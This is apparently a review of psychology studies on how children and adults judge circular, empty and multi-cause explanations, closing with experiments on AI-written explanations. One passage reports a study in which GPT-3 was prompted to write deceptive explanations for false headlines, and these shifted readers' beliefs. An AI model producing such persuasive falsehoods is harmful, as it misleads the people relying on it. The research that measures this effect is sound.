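| Arctic hares have white fur because their fur is white. | Arctic hares have white fur because it helps them hide in the snow. |

A reader can detect a circular explanation just by comparing it with the question. Someone who asks why certain animals have white fur already knows that the fur is white, so an answer that only repeats this adds nothing. A non-circular answer adds a new claim, but the comparison can't show whether that claim is true. "Because they eat snow" would pass this test even though it is false. Someone who is good at spotting circularity may therefore still accept false explanations.

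Comparing an answer with the question is harder when a label or jargon hides the repetition. People also have to remember the question while they listen to the answer, which may be difficult for young children.

### Preschool children

*Three-year-olds show greater suspicion of circular arguments than adults* (Jarrett, 2014) describes experiments by Hugo Mercier and others with 84 children aged three to five and a group of adults. In three illustrated stories, a girl was looking for her dog. One character said the dog had gone one way "because I've seen him go in this direction". Another said the dog had gone the other way "because he went in this direction". Even the three-year-olds more often believed the character who had seen the dog.

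In a second test, one character gave a circular argument for where a cat had gone, and another gave no argument. Three-year-olds trusted both characters about equally, but many four- and five-year-olds consistently trusted the one who gave the circular argument. Mercier and colleagues suggest that older children take circularity as a sign of authority, like saying "because I say so". In the stories about the dog, too, a minority of the older children and adults chose the circular argument every time, while no three-year-old did. This is weak evidence that three-year-olds are better judges, because their choices were less consistent in general, so fewer would have made the same choice three times whatever they thought of circular arguments.

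Corriveau and Kurkul (2014), in *Why Does Rain Fall?*, tested whether children also use the quality of explanations to decide whom to learn from. They showed pictures of two young women to 65 children aged three or five. Both women explained the same four familiar things, but one always gave circular explanations, such as that it rains "because water falls from the sky and gets us wet", while the other always gave non-circular ones, such as that clouds fill with water and get too heavy. The children said which explanation they agreed with. Later, the women gave equally good explanations of unfamiliar objects and different made-up names for other objects. The children again chose between them.

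About half of the children heard long explanations of the familiar things, and the rest heard short ones. The table shows how many times out of four, on average, children chose the non-circular explanation or the woman who had given it. An asterisk marks scores significantly above 2, the score expected from guessing.

| Choice | Age 3, long | Age 3, short | Age 5, long | Age 5, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
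| Non-circular explanation | 2.17 | 2.56* | 3.50* | 3.12* |
| Her explanation of a new object | 2.52* | 2.63* | 2.62* | 2.63* |
| Her name for a new object | 1.94 | 2.25 | 2.93* | 2.75* |

Three-year-olds preferred non-circular explanations to circular ones only when the explanations were short. Corriveau and Kurkul think this is because short explanations are easier to remember. Another possible reason is that the long circular explanation of rain mentioned that it is cloudy outside, which is a small part of the real answer. The short circular explanation left this out, so children may have noticed more easily that it explained nothing.

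Children who recognized the better explanations were more likely to learn from the woman who gave them. Of the 40 children who chose the non-circular explanation at least three times out of four, 58% sided with her on at least six of the eight later questions. Only 16% of the other 25 children did, close to the 14% expected from guessing.

All of the explanations of rain and plants contained the word "because", so children couldn't tell good ones from bad by listening for it. The word itself may influence them. Corriveau and Kurkul cite an experiment in which two speakers gave the same kind of reason for where a ball was hidden, but one introduced it with "because" and the other with "well". Four- and five-year-olds searched where the speaker who said "because" told them to. This may help explain why children of this age trusted a circular argument about the cat more than no argument.

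### Judging one explanation or comparing two

In 2008 Baum, Danovitch and Keil reported two experiments in which 77 children chose between circular and non-circular explanations. Children had a fragile preference for non-circular explanations by age five or six and a robust one by ten. But outside the laboratory, a child who asks a question usually gets only one answer, and has to notice that it is uninformative without having a better one to compare it with.

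In 2017, Candice Mills, Judith Danovitch and others studied how 53 children aged six, eight or ten judged circular explanations. The children heard questions about unfamiliar animals, such as why pangolins climb trees. They first rated single explanations on a five-point scale from two thumbs down to two thumbs up, and later chose between circular and non-circular explanations of the same thing.

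The eight- and ten-year-olds did well both at rating explanations and at choosing between them. The six-year-olds did not rate non-circular explanations significantly higher than circular ones, but they chose the non-circular explanation more often than chance when they heard both. Hearing a non-circular explanation may show a child what the circular one lacks. However, the children always did the ratings first, so practice may have helped them with the choices. A choice can also reveal a slight preference that ratings miss, for example when a child would give both explanations two thumbs up.

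Comparing two explanations doesn't always help people judge them better, and it seems to strengthen the effect of irrelevant neuroscience. Comparison makes any difference between the explanations easier to see, including differences unrelated to quality.

In a second study, with 87 children, Mills and colleagues asked how things work instead of why. This time even the six-year-olds rated non-circular explanations higher than circular ones. But no age group rated the circular explanations below the middle of the scale on average, although the children gave low ratings to bizarre or irrelevant explanations. Children seem to consider circular explanations mediocre rather than useless.

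This may be partly because some of the circular explanations contained some information. One in the first study was that baby tapirs have spotted coats because they are born with more spots than adults. A child who has never heard of a tapir learns from this that the adults have fewer spots.

The researchers also let children take home cards with facts about the animals. In the second study, children who rated circular explanations lower took more cards (a correlation of −0.24), even when the researchers controlled for verbal intelligence. They suggest that children who notice a gap in an explanation want to fill it. But the correlation is weak, and children were just as interested in animals whose explanations had been good. It may instead be that curious children are more critical of explanations.

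Judging the evidence for an explanation is harder than noticing that the explanation is uninformative. In *How Helpful is this Observation?* (2020), Danovitch, Mills and colleagues told children that a snapping turtle stands on its hind legs to look larger and scare off predators. The children then rated how helpful various observations would be for finding out whether this was right. One was that predators swim away from a puffed-up blowfish, and another was that snapping turtles prefer water with a muddy bottom. The blowfish observation is more relevant because it is an example of the same process in another animal. In the first study, with 48 children, nine- and ten-year-olds rated observations like the blowfish one as more helpful, but seven- and eight-year-olds rated both kinds about equally. By age seven or eight, most children in Mills and colleagues' experiments could recognize that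 a circular explanation was worse than a non-circular one.

### Experts, dominant speakers and voice assistants

Children also consider who is speaking. Clegg, Kurkul and Corriveau (2019), in *Trust me, I'm a competent expert*, had 131 children choose between explanations from a scientist in a lab coat, who "knows all about living things", and a girl who knew all about stores. At first, both gave equally good explanations of unfamiliar objects. Then they explained four things in nature, such as why bees buzz. For some children, only the scientist's explanations were circular, and for others, only the girl's were. Finally, both again gave equally good explanations of new objects. The table shows how many times, out of four, children chose the scientist.

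| Stage | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good explanations at the start | 2.16 | 2.58 | 3.00 | 2.71 |
| Scientist's explanations circular | 1.94 | 1.91 | 1.82 | 0.63 |
| Scientist's explanations non-circular | 1.93 | 2.41 | 3.07 | 3.67 |
| New objects, after circular explanations | 1.61 | 2.26 | 2.45 | 2.00 |
| New objects, after non-circular explanations | 1.64 | 2.73 | 3.27 | 2.56 |

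Children aged four and older initially trusted the scientist more than the girl. When the scientist's explanations were circular, five-year-olds chose her and the girl about equally often, as if her title made up for the poor explanations. Seven-year-olds mostly chose the girl. The study included only 17 seven-year-olds, so their averages are rough, but they differed greatly between the two conditions (3.67 against 0.63).

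After the scientist gave a few bad explanations, the five-year-olds still chose her more often than chance for new objects, though less often than at the start. The three-year-olds showed no preference at any stage. Clegg and colleagues used some of the same explanations as Corriveau and Kurkul, so this result is a reason for caution about Corriveau and Kurkul's finding that three-year-olds prefer short non-circular explanations.

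Ma, Cui and Wan (2024) studied social dominance instead of expertise, with 202 Chinese and American children whose average age was nearly six. Children strongly preferred non-circular explanations (*d* = 1.10) even when the speaker who gave them was subordinate to the one who gave circular explanations. But they did not prefer to learn new information from either speaker. Dominance therefore seems to have offset good explanations when children decided whom to learn from, but not when they judged the explanations themselves.

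This result also bears on Mercier and colleagues' idea that children take circular arguments as a sign of authority. If children deferred to authority whenever they noticed it, they would have accepted circular explanations from a speaker who was actually dominant. Perhaps authority matters more when nobody offers a better explanation, as in the test with the cat.

Children may also trust a device so much that the quality of its explanations makes little difference. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, had 310 children aged four to six choose between a voice assistant, such as Alexa, and either another child or a teacher. The children preferred to ask the voice assistant science questions and tended to endorse its explanations. In the experiment with another child, their endorsements on the first question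 did not depend significantly on whether the assistant or the other child gave the circular explanation.

One possible reason is that children stuck with the person they had just said they would ask. The non-circular explanations were also harder to understand. A child had to know something about gills, oxygen and blood to follow the one about how fish breathe, whereas the circular one was only that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land. A child who can't follow an explanation may not realize that it contains more information.

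### Circular arguments among adults

The neuroscience experiments showed that adults usually rate circular explanations lower than good ones but often fail to choose the good one even when they see both.

Adults may also recognize that an argument is circular without objecting to it. Suppose a woman says that a restaurant must be good because it is always full, and then that it is always full because it is good. She has used her conclusion to support itself. She could repeat a claim without being circular by saying that the restaurant is good because the chef is skilled, and that it is expensive because it is good. But if her listener already agrees that the restaurant is good, she doesn't need to prove it, so the listener may not object to the circular argument.

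In experiments published in 2002, Lance Rips tested how adults respond to such differences. When people judged whether an argument was circular, they relied heavily on whether it repeated a claim and on the claim's role in the argument, but very little on whether the claim rested on something the speakers had agreed on. When they judged whether an argument was reasonable, agreement mattered, and the claim's role mattered much less. So asking people whether an argument is reasonable is not a good way to tell whether they have noticed that it is circular.

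### An empty reason at a copying machine

The best-known experiment on empty reasons measured people's behavior, not their ratings of an explanation. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. The experimenter gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a placebic one ("because I have to make copies"). The placebic reason has the form of an explanation but is uninformative, because everyone who uses a copying machine has to make copies.

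The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The researchers counted the request as a small favor if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and as a large favor if that person had fewer.

| Reason | Agreed to a small favor | Agreed to a large favor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (of 15 people) | 24% (of 25) |
| Placebic | 93% (of 15) | 24% (of 25) |
| Real | 94% (of 16) | 42% (of 24) |

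The placebic reason worked as well as the real one when the favor was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favor was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favor if it comes with a reason, and pay attention to the reason's content only when agreeing takes more effort.

Popular accounts often leave out the large favors. The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses some of these accounts in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), including a news article and a business book that treat "because" as a magic word. Across small and large favors combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the placebic reason and 62.5% with the real one.

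The experiment was also too small to support firm conclusions. With the placebic reason, 14 of 15 people agreed to a small favor, compared with 9 of 15 without it, a difference of 33 percentage points. Gelman calculates a standard error of 14 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 5 to 60 points. The main claim, that the placebic reason helps more with small favors than with large ones, is even less certain. That difference is also 33 points, but its standard error is 19, so chance could have produced it.

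Attempts to repeat the result have not been encouraging. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes reported three more experiments at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In the first, people were less willing to agree when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". Both reasons begin with "because", so people must have paid some attention to the meaning. The other two experiments did not reproduce Langer and colleagues' results, but they were only partial replications, with some different wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This is consistent with their original results, but the theory is hard to test unless they can say in advance when people will be mindful.

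The consultancy Irrational Labs describes another test of the word "because", a 2018 experiment in which researchers texted teenagers reminders to wear a device that recorded their physical activity. Some reminders began "Because your participation is precious", and others gave no reason. The reason made no reliable difference to how long the teenagers wore the device. But wearing a device for a week is more trouble than waiting for someone to copy five pages, so Langer and colleagues might not have expected an effect.

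### Failing to notice and not caring

Even if the copying machine result is real, it doesn't show that people failed to notice the empty reason. Someone with 30 pages to copy loses little by letting a stranger with five pages go first, so they may notice that "I have to make copies" is no reason at all and still agree rather than argue. They might also take the words as a polite way of saying that the copies are urgent.

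Langer and colleagues think that people listened more carefully when the request was more demanding. But the results for large favors also fit another interpretation: people may have listened equally carefully to both kinds of request, and weighed the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them. The results for small favors can't settle the matter, because almost everyone who heard any reason agreed. Only one person refused after hearing the placebic reason, and one after hearing the real reason. The real reason could hardly have increased agreement further, even if people had thought it much better.

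This problem is less serious in the experiments with children. Mills and colleagues asked children how well an explanation answered a question, so a child who noticed the circularity had a reason to mention it. Some pointed it out unprompted, with comments such as "that doesn't answer the question!"

Researchers could test whether people at the copying machine noticed the fault in the stranger's reason by asking them afterward what the reason was and how good it was. People who remember the words and call them a poor reason probably noticed the fault and let it pass, while those who remember only that the stranger had a reason may never have noticed the fault.

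## Ratings of large collections of everyday explanations

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the explanations themselves and changed one feature at a time. Everyday explanations are rarely as empty as "because their fur is white", and they differ in many ways at once. Some psychologists have therefore collected explanations that people really wrote and asked laypeople to rate them.

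### Answers from Reddit

In 2017, Jeffrey Zemla, Steven Sloman, Christos Bechlivanidis and David Lagnado published a study of answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. They chose eight popular questions about history, public health, law and social policy, and three answers to each. The answers to each question proposed different causes or gave different evidence for the same cause.

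Each of 235 Americans read one answer, so about ten people read each one. They rated how much they agreed that it was a good explanation, then answered 20 more questions about it, such as whether it had gaps or seemed true. The researchers averaged the ratings of each answer and calculated how strongly each feature correlated with quality across the 24 answers, allowing for differences between the questions that the answers addressed. They also diagrammed the causes in each answer and counted the root causes, which the answer mentions but does not explain.

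| Feature of the answer | Measured by | Correlation with rated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Its parts fit together | Participants | 0.82 |
| It is well articulated | Participants | 0.79 |
| It has gaps | Participants | −0.65 |
| Number of root causes | Researchers | 0.64 |
| Number of words | Researchers | 0.60 |
| It is complex | Participants | 0.49 |
| It fits what the reader already knows | Participants | 0.47 |
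| Average number of steps from a root cause to the outcome | Researchers | 0.08 (not significant) |

Readers seem to have judged an answer mainly by how coherent it was. Once the researchers controlled for coherence, how well an answer fit what readers already knew made no significant difference. Judging by coherence is risky because a false account can be perfectly coherent.

The researchers had expected people to prefer simple answers, but people gave higher ratings to answers they considered complex. The evidence is fairly weak. Complexity was not among the six ratings, out of 20, that still predicted quality after a strict correction for the number of tests. Even if one treats the 24 answers as independent, the true correlation between complexity and quality could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75. The result for root causes is somewhat firmer, and it held when the researchers controlled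 for how much each answer explained.

Readers also disliked answers that seemed to have gaps. Answers with more steps between cause and outcome did not get higher ratings, even though they should leave less out. Perhaps readers notice a missing cause more easily than a missing step, or some outcomes have shorter causal chains than others.

### What such ratings can show

Real answers show better than invented ones which features matter at the levels found in everyday explanations. But the researchers picked Reddit answers that differed noticeably in features such as complexity and use of evidence, rather than sampling at random, and a different selection could have produced different correlations.

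Features that occur together are also hard to separate. Longer answers seemed better articulated and got higher ratings. When the researchers analyzed length, root causes and articulation together, only articulation still predicted quality significantly (0.44), while root causes narrowly missed significance (0.43) and length had a weaker link (0.26). With so few answers, these figures are too imprecise to show which of the three matters most. Complex answers also seemed more expert, but that doesn't seem to fully explain their higher ratings, because the numbers of words and root causes still predicted quality when the researchers controlled for perceived expertise.

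The finding on articulation is puzzling because answers that seemed well articulated used rarer words and required a higher reading level, but neither predicted quality. The researchers suggest that an intelligent person may be good both at writing and at working out causes, even if good writing does not itself improve the ratings. In that case, articulation would be a sign of quality. But participants who couldn't check an answer may have called it good because it was well written. Researchers would need a separate measure of quality, such as experts' ratings, to find out whether well-written answers really are better.

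Another problem is that the same people rated both an answer's quality and its other features. Someone who liked an answer for any reason may have rated it higher on everything, which would inflate the correlations. The counts of words and root causes avoid this problem because they did not come from the participants.

Whether an answer seemed true was one of the six features that still predicted quality after the strict correction. But people may think an answer is good because they believe it, or believe it because it seems good. Their ratings of how credible and relevant the evidence was did not predict quality, so laypeople may pay little attention to evidence, although 24 answers are too few to rule out a moderate link.

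### Explanations that laypeople write

In a study published in 2023, Justin Sulik, Jeroen van Paridon and Gary Lupyan had laypeople write and rate thousands of answers to "why" questions on many subjects. Satisfaction with an answer depended most on whether it described a function or a mechanism. For example, a functional answer to why people sweat is that sweating cools the body. A mechanistic answer is that the brain detects a rise in temperature and signals the sweat glands to release fluid.

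Laypeople don't seem to insist on one type of explanation. They also seem to give higher ratings to informative explanations, which fits their usual preference for non-circular ones. But an explanation can describe a function or a mechanism and still be wrong. Describing a mechanism also makes an explanation longer, and the length may account for part of its appeal.

The writers were better at judging how accurate their answers were than how satisfying other people would find them. This doesn't contradict the illusion of explanatory depth, because people can overrate all their explanations and still know which are more accurate. A writer can compare an answer with what she remembers about the subject, but has to guess what a stranger knows and wants to know. The people who wrote explanations for Cruz and Lombrozo were also poor at predicting which ones readers would like.

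Among the mental abilities Sulik and his coauthors measured, insight problem solving had the strongest link to writing satisfying explanations. Insight problems are puzzles that people often solve by suddenly seeing them in a new way. The same ability might help a writer spot what a reader is missing, but the link could also reflect differences in education or writing skill.

### Joining two explanations

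Zemla and his coauthors ran an experiment to test whether adding causes improves an answer, which the Reddit correlations could not show. For each of six questions, they prepared two answers with entirely different causes and a third that combined the two. One question was why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. The first answer was that ethnic minorities and rural populations were exempt, and the second was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fines. Ninety people each rated one of the three answers to every question.

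For all six questions, the joined answer got a higher rating than the average of the two separate ones. Joining a good answer to a weak one could produce that result without improving on the good one, so a stricter test compares the joined answer with the better of the two. On that test, the joined answer was significantly better for three questions, narrowly missed significance for a fourth and was not clearly different for the other two. It never did worse than a separate answer, although most joined answers named more causes than participants had said a good answer should include. But the joined answers were also longer and seemed more detailed, so people may have liked the extra information rather than the extra causes.

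The researchers propose that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. In an invented example, each of two causes has a 60% chance of producing an outcome by itself. If both are present and act independently, the chance that at least one produces it is:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, or 84%

However, a second cause is a second claim that could be false. If two causes each have an independent 70% chance of having been present, the chance that both were present is 49%. Adding a cause makes the outcome less surprising but the whole explanation less likely to be true.

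Zemla and his coauthors suspect that readers often assume the causes in an explanation are real. They point out that one answer about China attributed population growth partly to a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. But this may not be an error, because in an aging population the share of people who die each year can rise even while people live longer.

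The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* offers another reason for the preference: people have learned that events of this kind usually have several causes. Before reading each answer, participants did say that a good one should include several. This expectation would make a single cause seem inadequate, but it doesn't explain why answers with more causes than people expected were also rated well.

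Ulrike Hahn, writing for the Psychonomic Society, compares multiple causes to multiple arguments. Several arguments may make a stronger case than one, and people may be right to find them more convincing. The comparison works best if the reader treats the causes as alternatives. With the figures above, the chance that at least one of the two causes was present is:

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, or 91%

Offering two candidate causes therefore makes a reader more likely to get at least one real cause, but also more likely to believe something false if they accept the whole answer. The benefit is smaller if both causes come from the same author, because someone who is wrong about one may well be wrong about the other. The comparison with arguments is also limited, because people usually give arguments to establish a claim that others doubt, while the person asking about China already accepts that its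 population wasn't falling.

### Why laboratory results on simplicity differ

In the disease task, people usually preferred one cause to two, sometimes even when two were more likely. Pacer and Lombrozo found that people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, but Reddit answers with more root causes, which are also unexplained, got higher ratings. Different definitions of simplicity therefore can't fully explain why the Reddit results conflict with those of the disease task.

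In the disease task, the single disease and the pair of diseases are rival explanations, so accepting one usually means rejecting the other. But the joined answer about China contains both of the shorter ones, so a reader can prefer it without rejecting either. In the original disease task, the diseases also always caused their symptoms, so adding a second disease could not make the symptoms more likely.

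People may also overlook what a simple explanation leaves out. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, give the example of an old clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems, while worn gears would cause only the first and a winding malfunction only the second. Suppose each fault has an 80% chance of being present, independently of the others. The two explanations then have these probabilities before anyone looks at the clock:

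spring-plugs only = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2%

gears and winding only = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%

The explanation with two faults is four times as likely, because the simpler one requires two common faults to be absent. In three studies with 982 people, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people tend to ignore absent causes, so they can prefer the simpler explanation even when it is less likely. This happened less when the researchers encouraged people to consider absent causes. Some of the preference for simplicity in the laboratory may therefore come from misjudging probabilities. In the experiment with joined answers, people rated how good an explanation was and didn't have to decide which causes were real.

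Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes experiments in which 2,820 people compared simple and complex ways of producing an outcome. They preferred the simple ones when they had no statistics on how reliable or common the causes were. When they had such statistics, the preference often weakened and reversed.

Everyday explanations also tend to include more detail about how a cause works, whereas the name of an invented disease tells a reader very little about how the symptoms arise. *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations* (Zemla, Sloman and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which including mechanisms made people less inclined to favor explanations with fewer causes. Zemla and colleagues argue that people often judge competing explanations by how likely they are to be correct, but that mechanisms let people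 judge explanations by how much they improve understanding. An explanation with more causes has room for more mechanisms.

Results from Liquin and Lombrozo fit this account. In their study of answers from a children's reference book, people were more satisfied with answers they considered more complex. But complexity no longer predicted satisfaction once the researchers controlled for other ratings, including how much people thought they had learned. The researchers suggest that by "complex," people may mean that an explanation contains a lot of information rather than that it names many causes.

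In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) propose that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. They gave 286 people short descriptions of invented events, such as a university's successful year. People expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex if the description contained three details instead of one (5.59 against 4.95 on a nine-point scale). In another study, 253 people expected more complex explanations when a description mixed good and bad news than when the news was all good or all bad. The number of details was the same, so longer descriptions can't be the only reason people expect more complex explanations.

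These two studies measured what people expected to like, so Lim and Oppenheimer tested what people actually liked by having 523 people rate explanations that earlier participants had written. Satisfaction rose by 0.52 points with each extra point of complexity on a ten-point scale for events with three details, and by 0.24 points for events with one detail. The difference supports the idea of matching, but if people wanted simple explanations for simple events, their satisfaction should have fallen as explanations of those events became more complex.

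Nearly all of these explanations gave only one or two causes. The ones that seemed more complex described their causes in more depth, so readers probably liked the elaboration rather than the number of causes. The same may be true of some of the Reddit answers, where complexity, length and the number of causes tended to go together.

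## Experiments on AI explanations of correct and incorrect answers

When people rated answers from Reddit, the researchers had no separate measure of which answers were good. Researchers who study AI assistance can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. They show people correct and incorrect answers from an AI system, some with an explanation and some without. If an explanation makes people accept more of both, its overall effect depends on how often the AI is right:

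change in accuracy = share of AI answers that are right × gain on those answers − share that are wrong × loss on those answers

### Diagnosing skin cancer

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both the gain from AI help when it was right and the loss when it was wrong. The study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. The laypeople judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole, both with and without help from an AI system that the researchers had trained for the task. The system was always right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two.

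One group saw only the system's prediction and confidence. The other groups also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The table shows how much each kind of help changed laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help from the AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
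|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations produced the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. They still helped the most overall, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. On average, AI assistance raised laypeople's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The AI's accuracy was 83.3%, so laypeople would have done better by copying all its predictions.

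There were only two possible diagnoses, so a person agreed with the AI whenever both were right or both were wrong. With the written explanations, agreement therefore rose by 13.4 points for correct predictions and 21.1 points for incorrect ones. Discrimination, the difference between the two rates of agreement, fell by 7.7 points with the explanations and by 6.0 points with the prediction alone.

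Part of this fall occurred because people were already right about 70% of the photographs, so they had more accuracy to lose when the AI was wrong than to gain when it was right. The difference in lost accuracy between written explanations and the prediction alone is also barely statistically significant (p = 0.035). The results are clearer evidence that written explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's answers in general than that they make people worse judges.

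The explanations rarely mentioned signs that weren't there, but they often relied on features that were ambiguous or only partly visible. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so the explanation would seem plausible to a layperson. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague description fits many moles, so a layperson may find little in it to object to.

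The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three diseases that a photograph might show. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

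Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. This doesn't prove that they resisted bad advice, because they were right about only one case in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence, because the students deferred to incorrect advice more than the physicians did. As in the experiments on irrelevant neuroscience, knowledge of the subject seems to protect people, though not completely, since physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis.

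DHInsights reports that the written explanations also made physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, while Zewe reports that they made laypeople more confident in their wrong answers. A physician can compare an explanation with what she already knows about skin diseases, but a layperson may have to use it as his main evidence.

### Telling which answers are correct

A language model that answers a question assigns a probability to its answer, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can tell from the text whether the answer is correct. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions from academic and professional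 subjects, and others trivia questions.

The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had assigned. For each set of estimates, they calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | Score for the model's probabilities | Score for people's estimates |
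|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the discrimination gap. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were correct, but most of it didn't reach the reader. People had little else to judge the answers by, since they mostly lacked specialized knowledge of the subjects.

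The researchers also found a calibration gap. Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers given an 80% chance of being correct are correct. People's estimates were less well calibrated than the models' and, for the multiple-choice questions, were mostly too high. This may be partly because the researchers chose equal numbers of questions on which the models had low and high confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as usual would have overestimated it. That expectation can't explain the discrimination gap, because raising every estimate by the same amount doesn't change which answers get higher estimates.

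People who saw multiple-choice questions also chose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. It therefore made sense for these participants to accept the model's answers, even though they could hardly tell which ones were wrong.

### Longer answers

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others with a short one of 24 to 34 words. The rest contained only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

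People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the explanations did not make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and a statistical test moderately favored there being no real difference. The extra words made people trust all the answers more, much as irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and circular explanations.

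The wording also strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest for answers that began with "I am not sure" and highest for those that began with "I am sure". In this experiment, the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the models' own probabilities. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, they kept only the cases in which they happened to match, such as when an unsure model had used unsure wording. Both gaps became narrower. People's own answers to the questions didn't improve, probably because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know which other answer is right.

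*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may notice errors best in medium-length answers. The researchers showed 24 professionals 15 answers to critical-thinking questions, written by GPT-5 in August 2025. They had put an error into the conclusion of seven answers and left the reasoning before it correct. People had an estimated 54% chance of noticing a wrong answer if it was of medium length, compared with 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long.

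This is very weak evidence about length. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones), and with seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, one unusually easy question could have produced the pattern. Even the longest answer had only 150 words. The low detection rates are more interesting, because the conclusions no longer followed from the reasoning, so people could have found the errors without outside knowledge.

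### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

A model can also write an explanation for a claim that someone else has chosen, whether or not the claim is true. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3 complete the sentences "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for 28 headlines, and kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each.

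Each of 589 Americans rated how true 20 headlines were, from 1 to 5, and could change each rating after seeing feedback from the AI. About half saw only a label, true or false, and the rest also saw an explanation. Roughly half of the feedback each participant saw was deceptive. A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.32 points. Deceptive explanations also reduced belief in true headlines more than deceptive labels did.

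Danry and colleagues report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and suggest that falsehoods may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that deceptive explanations had more room to change ratings, even if they were no more convincing. Someone who already thinks that a true headline is probably true can't move much further toward "definitely true", but can move a long way in the other direction.

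Some of the deceptive explanations were logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the label would have to be right. Others were invalid, such as the explanation that a headline about the television network Newsmax's plans to expand was true because the network had supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. A network could have done both without planning to expand.

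An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), gives the details of this comparison. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. Readers can spot an invalid argument, such as a circular one, without knowing the subject, but they need to know the subject to spot a false premise in a valid argument.

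The finding about validity needs to be replicated. It depends on differences between only 28 deceptive explanations, which probably also differed in other ways. The statistical model also treated all the ratings as independent, although each person gave 20 of them, so the p-value is probably too low. The researchers also made a fact-checking mistake in a parallel experiment with trivia. They counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

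People who did well on puzzles with tempting wrong answers were not significantly less influenced by the deceptive feedback. Knowledge of a headline's topic didn't seem to protect people either. When people saw deceptive explanations, those who said they knew more about the topic believed false headlines slightly more. Participants rated their own knowledge, so this could be a sign of overconfidence and is weak evidence about real expertise.

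### Empty explanations and reasoning texts

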